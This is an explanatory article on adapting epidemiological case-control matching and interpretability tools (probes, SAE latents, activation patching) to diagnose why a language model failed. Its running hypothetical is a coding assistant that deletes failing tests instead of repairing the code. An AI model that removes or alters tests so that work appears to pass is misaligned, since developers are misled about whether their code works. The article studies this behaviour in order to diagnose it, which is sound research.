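# Matching failing and non-failing prompts to diagnose why a language model failed

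## What does it mean to match failing prompts with non-failing ones?

Matching prompts is a method for finding out why a language model failed. An investigator takes the prompts on which the model misbehaved, finds or writes similar prompts on which it behaved as it should, and compares the two groups. The comparison may cover only the text of the prompts, or also the numbers the model computes while processing them. Medical researchers have used the same design, called a case-control study, for decades to look for the causes of diseases. Choosing the second group is hard, because if the non-failing prompts also differ from the failing ones in subject, length or format, the comparison will mostly turn up those differences.

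Suppose a software company uses a coding assistant, a language model that can read a project's files, run its tests and edit its code. Sometimes, when a test fails, the assistant deletes the test instead of repairing the code. An engineer gathers the logs of these sessions, runs them through the model again and records its internal activity just before each deletion. For comparison, she also records its activity on ordinary chats about recipes, cover letters and history. The two groups differ strongly, and the clearest difference is activity that represents software testing. But that activity is present in every session with a test suite, including those in which the assistant repaired the code, so it distinguishes programming from chat but doesn't explain the deletions.

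### Cases, controls and where they come from

An epidemiologist would object to the recipes. In a case-control study, as Schulz and Grimes (2002) explain in *Case-control studies*, researchers form groups by outcome. For example, they take people with lung cancer as cases and people without it as controls, then look back to see how many in each group smoked. The controls supply the background level of smoking expected among the cases, but only if they come from the people who would have entered the study as cases had they fallen ill.

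In the invented example, a *case* is a logged session, including its whole context, in which the assistant deleted a failing test. A *control* is a comparison session without the deletion. The *source population* is all the logged sessions from which the cases came and in which a deletion would have been recorded as a case. Here, those are the sessions in which a test failed, the assistant had permission to edit the test files, and the log kept its edits. A session in which the assistant repaired the code is therefore included, but a chat about recipes is not, because it has no test to delete.

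The suspected cause is called the *exposure*. The engineer might suspect urgent instructions, such as "get the whole suite green before the demo", and check how often they occur among the cases and among the controls. *Matching* means choosing each control to resemble its case in some property, called the *matching variable*, such as programming language or session length. The purpose is to avoid confounding. Suppose that users grow impatient in long sessions and write more urgent instructions, and that the assistant also deletes more tests in long sessions because it has lost track of the code. Urgent instructions would then be more common among the cases even if they had no effect. Session length is a *confounder* here, a property linked to both the exposure and the failure, and comparing long sessions with other long sessions controls for it.

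Matching can also go too far, which epidemiologists call *overmatching*. If the engineer accepts only controls whose last instruction resembles the case's, urgent instructions will be about equally common in both groups, and she won't see the difference she was looking for.

An early study of AIDS, which Schulz and Grimes recount, shows how much the choice of controls can matter. The researchers compared patients diagnosed in San Francisco in 1983 and 1984 with two groups of uninfected people to see how the disease related to having had more than 100 sexual partners rather than five or fewer. With controls from the patients' own neighbourhoods, the odds ratio, a measure of how much more common an exposure is among cases than among controls, was 52. With controls from a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, it was 2.9, because people with many partners are more likely to attend such a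 clinic. *Tutorials in population neuroimaging* describes the same problem in studies that compare brains, where other systematic differences between the groups can hide a real association or produce a spurious one.

### Exposures in the prompt and exposures in the model

The engineer may suspect something in the prompt, like the urgent instruction, or something in the model, like an internal state that represents urgency. These are worth distinguishing because the prompt feature can cause the internal state. If the instruction produces the state and the state produces the deletion, both are causes. But the instruction may cause the deletion in some other way, in which case the state is a by-product that appears with every urgent instruction and doesn't contribute to the deletion. The recorded activity could look the same in both cases.

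Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran into this problem in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, which studies GPT-2 small, a very small language model with 124 million parameters. They gave it 300 sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. They then split its activity at one layer into 24,576 features and looked for those that differed most between failures and successes. The top feature was on average about 56 times as active on the failures, and its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys.

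The feature was responding to the word "keys". In 45 of the sentences the thing that changed hands was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those, compared with 19 of the other 255. When the researchers removed the feature from the model's computation, accuracy on the 45 sentences did not recover (it went from 6.7% to 4.4%). The exposure in the prompt, "the keys", held up across five versions of the sentence set, with a failure rate between 75% and 93%. The exposure in the model, the feature, did not hold up, because removing it did not help and it ranked first in only one of the five versions. However, the researchers removed only one feature at one layer, and several others separated the two groups almost as well. The word presumably acts through some internal state, and this test may have missed it.

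### What an investigator can measure inside a model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token position, 768 of them in GPT-2 small. The engineer recorded these numbers, which are called *activations*. Interpretability research, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, has several tools for working with activations.

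| Tool | What the investigator does | What she can ask about the deletions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Fits a simple classifier, or a single direction, that reads a property from the activations | Do the activations contain information about whether a deletion is coming? |
| SAE latents | Breaks each activation down into a few units, many of them interpretable | Which recognisable concepts are more active before a deletion than before a repair? |
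| Attribution | Uses gradients to estimate how much each activation contributed to the output | Which activations probably pushed towards deletion? |
| Activation patching | Replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another and measures the change in output | Does this activation carry the difference between deleting and repairing? |
| Steering | Adds a direction to the activations, or removes it | Do deletions become more or less frequent? |

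A probe can only show that the information is present, not that the model uses it. In the GPT-2 experiment, a probe on the raw activations, given one failure and one success, ranked the failure higher about 93% of the time. Based on the counts that Moghadasi and Ghaderi give, a rule that only checked for the word "keys" would have scored about 84% on the same measure, so much of the probe's performance could be matched by detecting a single word.

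An SAE, or sparse autoencoder, is a second network trained to represent each activation as a combination of a few units from a very large set. OpenAI calls these units SAE latents and describes them as often human-interpretable. The 24,576 features in the GPT-2 experiment were SAE latents. Their labels make results easier to read but can also mislead, as the keys example shows.

Patching is a direct test, but each activation needs its own run of the model. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes, to estimate the effect of every possible patch with two forward passes and one backward pass. He estimated that this reduces the computation around 30,000-fold for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The estimates are decent for small components and bad for large ones, and Nanda recommends using them to find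 candidates to check by actual patching.

Steering is the tool furthest removed from the logged event. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes how researchers use it to induce a behaviour by pushing activations in a chosen direction. The engineer may find a direction that makes the assistant delete tests when added, but that direction need not have caused the deletions in the logs. When results from several of these tools fit together, researchers may propose a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that they think produces the behaviour.

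### Two origins

The first case-control studies of smoking and lung cancer compared cancer patients with other patients in the same wards or hospitals, as Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2012) note in *Case–control studies*. Starting from the outcome suits rare diseases because researchers don't have to follow a whole town for years to find a few cases. They also don't need to know the mechanism. Case-control studies identified risk factors for AIDS, and blood banks used them to turn away high-risk donors before anyone had identified the virus. Similarly, a company could remove the assistant's permission to delete test files without knowing what happens inside the model.

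The interpretability tradition starts from a pair of runs that differ in one controlled respect. To find where a model stores facts, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They compared a clean run with a corrupted one, in which they added random noise to the name of the landmark. Then they restored single activations from the clean run to see which of them brought "Seattle" back. They credit the underlying idea, causal mediation analysis, to earlier work by Pearl and by Vig and colleagues.

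Noise has since become less common. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, instead recommend a second prompt that differs from the first in a single detail. To find where a model processes landmarks, an investigator can pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". Both prompts are in English and call for a location, so the components that handle those features do the same work in both runs and don't show up in the comparison. Pairing the first prompt with its Italian translation would instead locate where the model stores the language of the prompt. Researchers still build pairs this way. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count letters, uses prompts in which the word, the letter or both have changed. In much of this work, the model answers the "corrupted" prompt correctly, as when it places the Louvre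 in Paris, and the pair is used to study how the model does something well, so using such pairs to explain misbehaviour is a further step.

The biggest difference between the two traditions is that an epidemiologist cannot rerun a patient's life, for example to see how a smoker would have fared without cigarettes. Medicine comes closest when a person serves as their own control. Vandenbroucke and Pearce give the example of drivers who have had an accident. Researchers can compare whether a driver was on the phone at that moment with whether the same driver was on the phone at other times behind the wheel, such as in the previous week. Even then, the road and traffic will have been different. By contrast, an investigator who has the model can restore the logged context and run it again as often as the budget allows, either unchanged or with one sentence changed. This requires the same version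 of the model and the complete context, including every file and test result the assistant had read. Looking at activations also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside customer of an AI company usually lacks.

### Three sources of controls

The control least similar to the failing prompt is a prompt from another logged session, often with a different user, in which a test failed and the assistant repaired the code. Because such sessions really happened, a fair sample of them shows how common urgent instructions are in everyday use. But they differ from the failing prompt in many ways, and the engineer can match only on the few features she has recorded.

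An *edited counterpart* is a closer match. It is a copy of the case with one thing changed, such as removing the urgent sentence to see whether the model still makes the deletion. In interpretability papers, the two would be called the clean and corrupted prompts. The engineer knows what differs because she made the change. However, she can test only the causes she already suspects, and she tests them on a session that no user sent.

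The closest match for a failing prompt is the same prompt, run again. A model normally draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, so the same session can end in a deletion on one run and a repair on the next. A failing and a non-failing completion of one prompt form a *same-prompt pair*. Because both runs share the prompt, its topic, length and format cannot explain why they ended differently. For the same reason, the pair cannot show whether the urgent instruction contributed to the failure. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, relies on a similar ready-made contrast between the completion that people preferred and the one they did not.

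A prompt's *failure rate* is the share of its repeated completions that show the failure, and it matters for the other two kinds of control as well. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) generates five completions for each prompt, then samples more deeply to look for failures that the first five missed. A log holds only one completion per session, so a session in which the assistant repaired the code might have ended in a deletion on another run. The engineer's "non-failing" controls may therefore include some prompts that fail fairly often.

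No established protocol seems to join the two traditions for logged incidents and settle which sessions to take as controls, which to edit and how often to rerun each. The nearest thing may be *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), which matched failing prompts with non-failing ones much as an epidemiologist would. The researchers assembled 2,075 synthetic questions about mental health, each from a user background, a topic, a situation and a tone, and had Llama 3.3 answer them. Annotators judged that 13.2% of the answers left out necessary guidance. The researchers then paired failures with non-failures that were alike on three of the four elements and compared the fourth. User background made no detectable difference, but the situation did. In 135 pairs matched on the other three elements, the failing prompts were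 longer, at 21.6 words on average against 12.9, and harder to read.

Those pairs cover about half of the 273 omissions, and the researchers compared only the texts, not the activations. The model may have failed because of length itself or because of something that tends to come with length, such as a more complicated story. Cutting the extra words from the failing prompts and running them again would help to tell which.

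## Which logged prompts can serve as controls?

Controls have to come from the source population, so a logged session qualifies only if the engineer would have counted it as a case had the assistant deleted a test in it. Membership can change. Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues (1992) explain in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies* that a person who moves out of the study area leaves the source population.

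In a log, the rule mostly comes down to five things that cases and controls should share. These are the model version, the system prompt (standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation), the tools, the period and the detection route, meaning the way in which a failure would have come to the engineer's attention. A session without permission to edit test files could not have ended in a deletion. A session with last year's model shows how a different model behaved, and its activations may not be comparable, because retraining can change what each number represents. If the company added "never modify tests" to the system prompt in May, failures from April and repairs from June differ in that instruction as well as in whatever the users wrote. (If the engineer suspects the system prompt itself, it becomes the exposure, and she needs sessions with both versions.)

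A prompt can serve as a control if the model could have failed on it, even if the prompt had no chance of containing the suspected cause. Wacholder and colleagues give the example of a study of whether a cancer treatment causes leukaemia, in which a patient whose physician never prescribed the treatment is a valid control. Similarly, some coding sessions may start from an automated job whose fixed instruction never contains urgent wording. The assistant could still have deleted a test in those sessions, so they can be controls. Excluding them from the controls but not from the failures would make urgent wording look more common among non-failures than it is.

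### Coding sessions or general chats

Suppose the source population is 1,000,000 coding sessions, and the assistant deleted a failing test in 200 of them. The engineer suspects the phrase "make the tests pass", which occurs in 140 of the 200. She draws 1,000 of the non-failing coding sessions at random and finds the phrase in 180. She also searches 1,000 general chats and finds it in 10.

| | Failing sessions | Non-failing coding sessions | General chats |
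| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the phrase | a = 140 | b = 180 | b = 10 |
| Without the phrase | c = 60 | d = 820 | d = 990 |
| Odds ratio, ad/bc | | 10.6 | 231 |

The odds of finding the phrase are 140 to 60 among the failures and 180 to 820 among the non-failing coding sessions. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio, (140 × 820) / (180 × 60), or about 10.6. With the chats as controls, the same formula gives 231.

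The larger number mostly reflects how seldom people mention tests outside programming. Suppose the phrase had no effect, and so occurred in 18% of the failures (36 of 200), as it does in other coding sessions. Comparing the failures with the coding controls would then give the correct odds ratio of 1, but comparing them with the chats would still give about 22.

### Why a sample of the non-failures is enough

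The engineer looked at only one in a thousand of the non-failing sessions. To see why this doesn't distort the odds ratio, let A and C be the numbers of failing sessions with and without the phrase in the whole log, and B and D the corresponding numbers of non-failing sessions. If she keeps every failure and a random fraction f of the non-failures, she expects to have fB non-failures with the phrase and fD without it. The odds ratio is

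(A × fD) / (fB × C) = AD / BC

and f cancels. It only cancels if the sampling ignores the exposure. If non-failing sessions with the phrase are twice as likely to enter the sample, the denominator contains 2fB and the ratio comes out at half its true value. This can happen by accident, for example if the company stores a larger share of long sessions and users write the phrase more often in long sessions.

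The engineer has measured how common the phrase is in sessions with and without a deletion, but she wants to know how the chance of a deletion differs between sessions with and without the phrase. Breslow's handbook chapter *Case-Control Studies* credits Cornfield with showing, in 1951, that the odds ratio is the same for both comparisons, and that for a rare outcome it is close to the ratio of the risks. If 18% of all non-failing sessions contain the phrase, the assistant deleted a test in about 7.8 of every 10,000 sessions with the phrase and 0.73 of every 10,000 without it, again a ratio of 10.6.

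Calculating those rates requires the size of the whole population as well as the sample. Breslow recounts how Doll and Hill did this for lung cancer in 1952 by combining their cases and controls with official figures for population and deaths in Greater London. They estimated that each year the disease killed 0.14 of every 1,000 non-smoking men aged 45 to 64, compared with 4.74 of every 1,000 men that age who smoked at least 50 cigarettes a day. An engineer with a complete log already has the equivalent of the official figures.

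Logistic regression, which can take several features into account at once, behaves in much the same way. It models the logarithm of the odds of failure as

log odds = α + βx

where x is 1 if the session contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive what happens when failures enter the sample with probability p₁ and non-failures with probability p₀. By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure in the sample are the original odds multiplied by p₁/p₀, whatever the value of x, so

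log odds in the sample = α + log(p₁/p₀) + βx

and only the intercept moves. In the example, p₁ is 1 and p₀ is about 0.001, which adds 6.9. The intercept goes from −9.5 in the full log to −2.6 in the sample, and β stays at 2.36, the logarithm of 10.6. *Combining case-control studies for identifiability and efficiency improvement in logistic regression* (2021) traces the general result to Prentice and Pyke (1979) and notes that a single case-control study cannot recover the original intercept. The engineer can recover it by subtracting the 6.9, because she knows how many sessions she left out.

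All of this assumes the regression has the right form. Fithian and Hastie describe a hypothetical disease in which eating oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. A regression that allows oatmeal only one effect gives an odds ratio of about 4.0 in the full population, where most of the disease occurs in people with a family history. In a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, the same regression gives 0.44, because people without a family history carry more weight. "Make the tests pass" could also have opposite effects, encouraging deletions in long sessions and careful repairs in short ones. The engineer would then have to estimate its effect separately for long and short sessions.

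### How reports, flags and retention rules select sessions

An investigator can define a population and look for every case in it, or start from the cases and work out which population they came from. If the engineer defines her population as every session in March in which a test failed, the hard part is finding all the deletions. If she starts from a folder of user complaints, those complaints are all the cases by definition, but it is hard to tell which other users would have complained if the model had done the same to them.

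Complaints can also misrepresent what goes wrong. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) covers 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and attributes the main reliability problems to environments, configuration and deployment rather than to flaws in the models. That may be right, but users are very likely to notice a program that won't start and may overlook a deleted test for months, so a collection of complaints can't show which kind of failure is more common.

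Wacholder and colleagues discuss this problem for studies of male infertility. An infertile man becomes a case only if he is trying to have children and seeks medical help, so the controls should be men who would have sought help too. Otherwise the study may find characteristics of men who go to the doctor rather than causes of infertility. Similarly, the users in the log who complain about deleted tests may be experienced developers who read every change. If they also write "make the tests pass" more often than other users, the phrase will appear to cause the deletions even if it doesn't.

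Hospital studies often deal with this by taking controls from patients with other diseases. The engineer could take sessions that users reported for some other fault, such as slow replies. This works only if users who reported slow replies would also have reported a deleted test, and if the phrase is unrelated to slow replies. The second condition looks doubtful, since an assistant that keeps running a test suite will be slow. Breslow repeats the standard advice to mix several kinds of complaint, so that one bad choice doesn't spoil the whole control group.

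Automated flags can create a similar bias. Suppose the phrase has no effect, but a monitoring system catches 80% of the deletions in sessions with the phrase and only 20% in the others, perhaps because its designers wrote a rule after seeing a few such sessions. The odds ratio will be about 4. Epidemiologists call this detection bias. Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues (2007), in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, give the example of a study of diabetes and glaucoma. Women with diabetes might have had more eye examinations, and so more chances of a diagnosis. The researchers therefore compared how many examinations each group had and adjusted for the difference.

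The engineer can do better because a deleted test leaves a trace in the edit history, so she can search every session for deletions in the same way, whether or not anyone complained. For failures that take judgement to recognise, such as bad advice, she would have to have one classifier or one group of annotators assess a random sample of all sessions. Ni and colleagues avoided the problem in their mental health study by assessing the answers to all 2,075 prompts.

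Retention rules can make the cases older than the controls. If a company keeps flagged sessions for a year and deletes the others after 30 days, most of the cases will be old and all of the controls will be recent, with a different system prompt and possibly a different model. Wacholder and colleagues explain that an exclusion doesn't harm the comparison if it applies equally to both groups, because it only narrows the population under study. So the engineer can drop all cases older than 30 days. If that leaves too few, the company will have to start keeping a random sample of unflagged sessions for longer and wait for more cases to accumulate.

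The records of the two groups should also be equally complete. After an incident, someone may save the failing session's entire context, while the log keeps only the last few messages of ordinary sessions. If this hides half of the phrases in the controls, the engineer will find 90 instead of 180, and the odds ratio will rise from 10.6 to 23.6. She should cut the failing sessions to the same length before searching them. The result may still be wrong, but errors that affect both groups equally usually pull an odds ratio towards 1, while unequal errors can produce an association where none exists.

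### Choosing the moment of comparison

A coding session can last for hours, so the engineer has to decide at which point to compare it with others. Epidemiologists address this problem with the *nested case-control study*. They follow a known group of people over time, and whenever someone falls ill, they draw controls at random from those who are still under observation and healthy at that time. *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies* (Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues, 1992), the third paper of the same series, adds that a control who falls ill later remains a valid control and can enter the study again as a case.

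If the assistant deleted a test at its 40th action, the controls should be sessions in which it also reached a 40th action, had a failing test and had not yet deleted any test. The assistant may still delete a test later in a control session, such as at action 60. In both groups, the engineer counts the phrase only if the user wrote it before action 40. If she searched the controls to the end, the phrase would have more chances to appear in them than in the cases, and the odds ratio would be too low.

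Nested sampling is especially useful when the outcome is known for everyone but the exposure takes a lot of money or computation to measure. Ngo, Inouye and colleagues (2017) used it in *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* to study IL-6, an inflammatory protein, and delirium after surgery in older patients. They had assessed every patient for delirium but could not afford to run the blood tests on all of them, so they tested 39 matched pairs. The engineer is in a similar position. Searching a million sessions for a phrase takes little computation, so she doesn't need a sample for that. But to record activations she has to run the model again on each session, and with 200 cases and 1,000 controls she needs 1,200 runs instead of a million.

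### Why one completion is a weak label

A session can serve as a control for estimating a phrase's odds ratio if it did not end in a deletion when it was logged. The controls represent all the sessions at risk, including those in which the assistant might easily have deleted a test. A comparison of activations is more sensitive to such sessions, because a model's activations on a given prompt before it begins to answer are the same whether or not the answer fails (apart from small numerical differences). A prompt that fails 20% of the time has an 80% chance of being logged without a failure in a single run. If it is used as a control, its activations may contain the same internal state that the engineer hopes to find only in the cases.

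How often this happens depends on how she chooses the controls. If all 200 failures came from prompts with a failure rate of 20%, the log would contain about 1,000 such prompts, and about 800 of them would appear as non-failures. A random draw of 1,000 controls would include about one of those 800. But if she picks controls because they resemble the cases, those 800 are among the sessions she is most likely to pick.

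Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much a model's answers to the same request vary. He gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens) and five random seeds at each. A second language model judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or complied. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the label based on all the runs 92.5% of the time overall, but disagreed about a quarter of the time on requests whose labels varied. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. These models are small, and the rates may be quite different for a large coding assistant.

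The remedy is to rerun each candidate several times, but a prompt that never fails in those reruns may still have a sizable failure rate. If a prompt has failure rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent reruns is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with n reruns without a failure.

| Reruns without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that a prompt with a 20% rate passes | Chance that a prompt with a 2% rate passes |
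| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 98% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% | 82% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | almost none | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | almost none | 0.2% |

A prompt that doesn't fail in 30 reruns could still have a failure rate of almost 10%. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) used 100 completions per prompt instead of 10 to study toxic output, because most of its prompts were very unlikely to produce any.

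### When a low-rate prompt counts as a control

How low a control's failure rate must be depends on how often the cases fail. If a case fails in 12 of 30 reruns, its true failure rate is very likely above 20%, so a prompt that fails 2% of the time is a good control for it. If a case fails only about 5% of the time, a candidate that passes all 30 reruns might still fail just as often. Before looking at any activations, the engineer should therefore rerun the cases, then choose a cutoff well below their failure rates and enough reruns to test candidates against it.

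To save computation, she can rerun every candidate ten times, discard any that fail, and rerun the rest 100 more times. She should estimate their failure rates from the second batch alone, because some of them will have passed the first by luck. Similarly, she should leave the original failure out of a case's failure rate, since the case is in the study only because that failure happened. Some cases may not fail again in 30 reruns. They are still real failures, but they are poorly suited to comparing activations.

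The reruns should use the same temperature and other settings as the deployed assistant. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so a prompt that normally fails 20% of the time may never fail. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless completions will also flag at least one of 30 harmless completions about 45% of the time, so the engineer should check flagged completions by hand before she rejects a candidate.

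When the engineer compares activations, prompts with intermediate failure rates are best left out of both groups. Ngo and colleagues similarly required that their controls had shown no delirium, even partial, on any day in hospital. Prompts that sometimes fail can still supply same-prompt pairs. But the controls that remain after she removes these prompts no longer represent the log, so she needs the original random sample to estimate how common a phrase is.

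### What a rerun cannot restore

A rerun needs the complete context, but a log that contains every message may still lack the files the assistant read, the results of its commands or the web pages it opened. A page may have changed since the original run. If the old version contained an instruction that led to the deletion, the rerun will not reproduce the deletion, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the prompt rarely fails.

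The engineer can feed the saved tool results back to the model up to the action before the deletion, then let it choose the next action many times. This gives the failure rate at that point, and she can measure the same rate for a control at a comparable point. It doesn't give the failure rate of the whole session, because in a fresh run the assistant might have run a different test at action 12 and never reached that situation. The log has no result for a command the assistant didn't run, so to continue past one, she needs a working copy of the project as it was at the time, including its dependencies and any outside services. A user's later messages raise the same difficulty, because they were replies to what the assistant had actually done.

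The engineer has to exclude sessions she can't restore, and she must apply this rule equally to cases and controls. Even then, the exclusions may change what she finds. Breslow mentions Wacholder's argument that a study which excludes cancer patients without a tissue diagnosis may lose people from small rural hospitals, who are more likely to have worked in agriculture. Similarly, sessions that relied on live services may differ from those that ran entirely on stored files. The engineer can check this in the text before she records any activations, by comparing how often the phrase occurs in the sessions she could and couldn't restore, separately for failures and non-failures.

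## What should a failing prompt and its control have in common?

For each of her 200 failing sessions, the engineer can choose among almost a million non-failing ones. Picking the most similar one leaves few differences that could explain why one session failed and the other didn't. But according to *Analysis of matched case-control studies* (Pearce, 2016), matching on a property in a case-control study doesn't remove confounding by that property, although people commonly believe it does. Matching can even add a bias that didn't exist in the source population, which the analysis then has to remove. At most, matching itself makes the estimate more precise.

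### Matching on session length

Suppose half of the 200 failures come from long sessions and half from short ones, while only 20% of the non-failing sessions are long. The phrase "make the tests pass" occurs in 50% of the long non-failing sessions and 10% of the short ones, or 18% overall, as before. Among the failures, it occurs in 90% of the long sessions and 50% of the short ones. For each failure, the engineer now draws one non-failing session at random from the same length group.

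| | Failures with the phrase | Failures without it | Controls with the phrase | Controls without it | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long sessions | 90 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 9 |
| Short sessions | 50 | 50 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| All sessions | 140 | 60 | 60 | 140 | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 in both long and short sessions. With the 1,000 random controls she got 10.6, which was somewhat too high because both the phrase and the deletions are more common in long sessions. If she matches on length but then ignores it and pools the long and short sessions, she gets 5.4, which is too low and further from 9.

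The phrase appears in 18% of the source population, and the controls are supposed to reflect that rate. She made half of them long sessions, which raised the rate among the controls to 30% (60 of 200). Pearce gives a more extreme example, a study that tests whether poverty causes early death by using a living sibling of each dead person as the control. Because poverty runs in families, the siblings would be about as rich or poor as the people they were matched to, and the study would find little connection between poverty and death.

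The engineer can recover the correct ratio by going back to the pairs. On average, the 200 pairs would divide as follows.

| | Control has the phrase | Control lacks the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case has the phrase | 50 | 90 |
| Case lacks the phrase | 10 | 50 |

In 100 pairs, the case and the control either both have the phrase or both lack it, so these pairs can't show whether it matters. The other 100 are *discordant pairs*. Only the case has the phrase in 90 of them and only the control has it in 10, a ratio of 9.

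To see why this works, let p be the share of failing sessions of a given length that contain the phrase, and q the share of non-failing sessions of that length. Among N pairs, she expects Np(1 − q) in which only the case has the phrase and Nq(1 − p) in which only the control has it. Dividing the first by the second gives

p(1 − q) / q(1 − p)

which is the odds ratio for sessions of that length. For long sessions it is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.1), or 9. The short sessions give the same ratio, so adding up the pairs from both groups doesn't change it. Where the pairs differ in further respects, researchers usually turn to conditional logistic regression, which extends the same within-pair comparison to several variables.

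Pearce's worked example has 390 cases and an exposure that doubles the odds of disease at any given age. Old people are ill more often and exposed less often, so the exposure looks slightly protective in the whole population, with an odds ratio of 0.86. Matching on age but ignoring age in the analysis gives 1.68. The discordant pairs, 96 against 48, give the correct ratio of 2.00, as does an unmatched study that adjusts for age.

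### Why matching leaves a bias

A causal diagram, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, makes the reason easier to see. The effect the engineer wants to measure is the arrow from the phrase to deletion. Session length confounds it because length has an arrow to both the phrase and deletion, which creates a second route between them. Matching doesn't remove any of these arrows, because users still grow impatient in long sessions and the assistant still loses track of the code.

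Matching adds a fourth point to the diagram, for whether a session enters the study. The engineer takes every failure but only a few non-failures, which she chooses by length, so arrows run into this point from both deletion and length. Looking only at the sessions that entered creates a new link between length and deletion in her data, and so another route between the phrase and deletion. *Causal Diagrams* (Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto, 2020) uses a diagram of this kind to show that a matched study has both the original confounding and a selection bias, and that adjusting for the matched variable deals with both.

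The new link makes long sessions equally common among cases and controls, so it cancels the whole association between length and deletion. But part of that association existed only because long sessions contain the phrase more often and the phrase leads to deletions, so the matching overcorrects. Among sessions that contain the phrase, long ones have about 1.4 times the odds of a deletion that short ones have in the full log, but 0.36 times the odds in her matched sample.

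If the phrase has no effect, the selection bias and the confounding cancel exactly, as Mansournia, Jewell and Greenland (2018) explain in *Case–control matching*. Suppose the phrase were as common in failing sessions as in non-failing sessions of the same length. The random controls would still give an odds ratio of about 1.95 because of the confounding, while the length-matched controls would give 1 even if she pooled them.

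This matters when the engineer compares thousands of SAE latents without a particular one in mind. A latent that only tracks session length will not stand out against length-matched controls, however crude the comparison. But a latent that contributes to the deletions and is also more active in long sessions will seem to contribute less than it does, and she may overlook it. She can avoid this by comparing activations within pairs or within length groups. All of this assumes that length is the only confounder. *Case–control matching on confounders revisited* (Mansournia and Poole, 2023) finds the same assumption in earlier theoretical work on matching.

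Epidemiologists disagree about what to call the bias. Pearce says that matching introduces confounding. Mansournia and colleagues prefer "selection bias", arguing that confounding comes from causes in the source population, which the choice of controls can't change. Both recommend adjusting for the matched variable.

### What matching gains

The engineer could have adjusted for length without matching. Of her 1,000 random controls, 200 are long sessions, 100 of which contain the phrase, and 800 are short sessions, 80 of which contain it. Comparing the failures with these controls within each length group also gives an odds ratio of 9.

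Matching helps when the confounder is so strongly related to the failure that a random sample contains few controls resembling the cases. Mansournia and colleagues give the example of age and cancer. Most cancer patients are old and most people are not, so a study without matching would compare old patients with young controls and rely on a formula to correct for the difference. Similarly, if 190 of the 200 failures came from long sessions and only 2% of the other sessions were long, a random sample of 200 controls would contain about four from long sessions.

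In the running example, matching on length does not make the engineer's estimate more precise. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 5.3 to 15.4 with 200 controls matched on length, and 5.3 to 15.2 with 200 random controls and adjustment for length. Length has only a weak effect on deletions once the phrase is taken into account, and Mansournia and colleagues warn that matching can lose precision in such cases. Even in Pearce's example, where age has a large effect, matching narrows the interval only from 1.38–2.89 to 1.42–2.81.

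More controls would help her more. With all 1,000 random controls, the interval runs from 6.1 to 13.2. Faresjö and Faresjö (2010), in *To Match or Not to Match in Epidemiological Studies*, found something similar with real data. They compared the quality of life of 347 patients with irritable bowel syndrome first with 1,041 controls matched on age and sex, then with all 2,727 people in their control group. The results were almost the same, but the matched comparison had slightly less statistical power, presumably because it left out more than half of the controls.

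An engineer studying a phrase should use many random controls and adjust for length. If she is studying activations, she may be able to run only a few hundred controls, so she has more reason to match them to the failing prompts on whatever strongly affects the failure.

### Which properties to match on

Whether to match on a property depends on how it is causally related to the exposure and the failure. When the exposure is the phrase "make the tests pass", the candidate properties fall into three groups.

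| Relation to the phrase and the deletion | Examples | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confounder: affects both, or stands in for something that does | Programming language, requested task, length of the session so far, available tools | Match or adjust |
| Step on the causal path: the phrase affects it, and it affects the deletion | The model's plan, its first tool call | Leave free |
| Consequence of the deletion | The user's complaint, later messages, total length of the session | Never match |

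Suppose the phrase leads to deletions because it makes the model open the test file first instead of the code under test. If the engineer accepts only controls with the same first tool call as the case, the model will have opened the test file first in both sessions of such a pair, and the phrase may appear to have no effect. Mansournia and colleagues describe a similar problem in studies of deaths around birth that use the next surviving baby at the same hospital as the control. Pregnancy complications can determine which hospital a woman goes to, and the hospital affects the baby's chances of survival, so matching on hospital hides part of the effect of the complications.

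They say this bias can't be corrected unless researchers know how many births each hospital had and can use those numbers to undo the matching. The engineer can do this because her log contains the equivalent numbers. She can also draw new controls, though she would have to run the model on them again.

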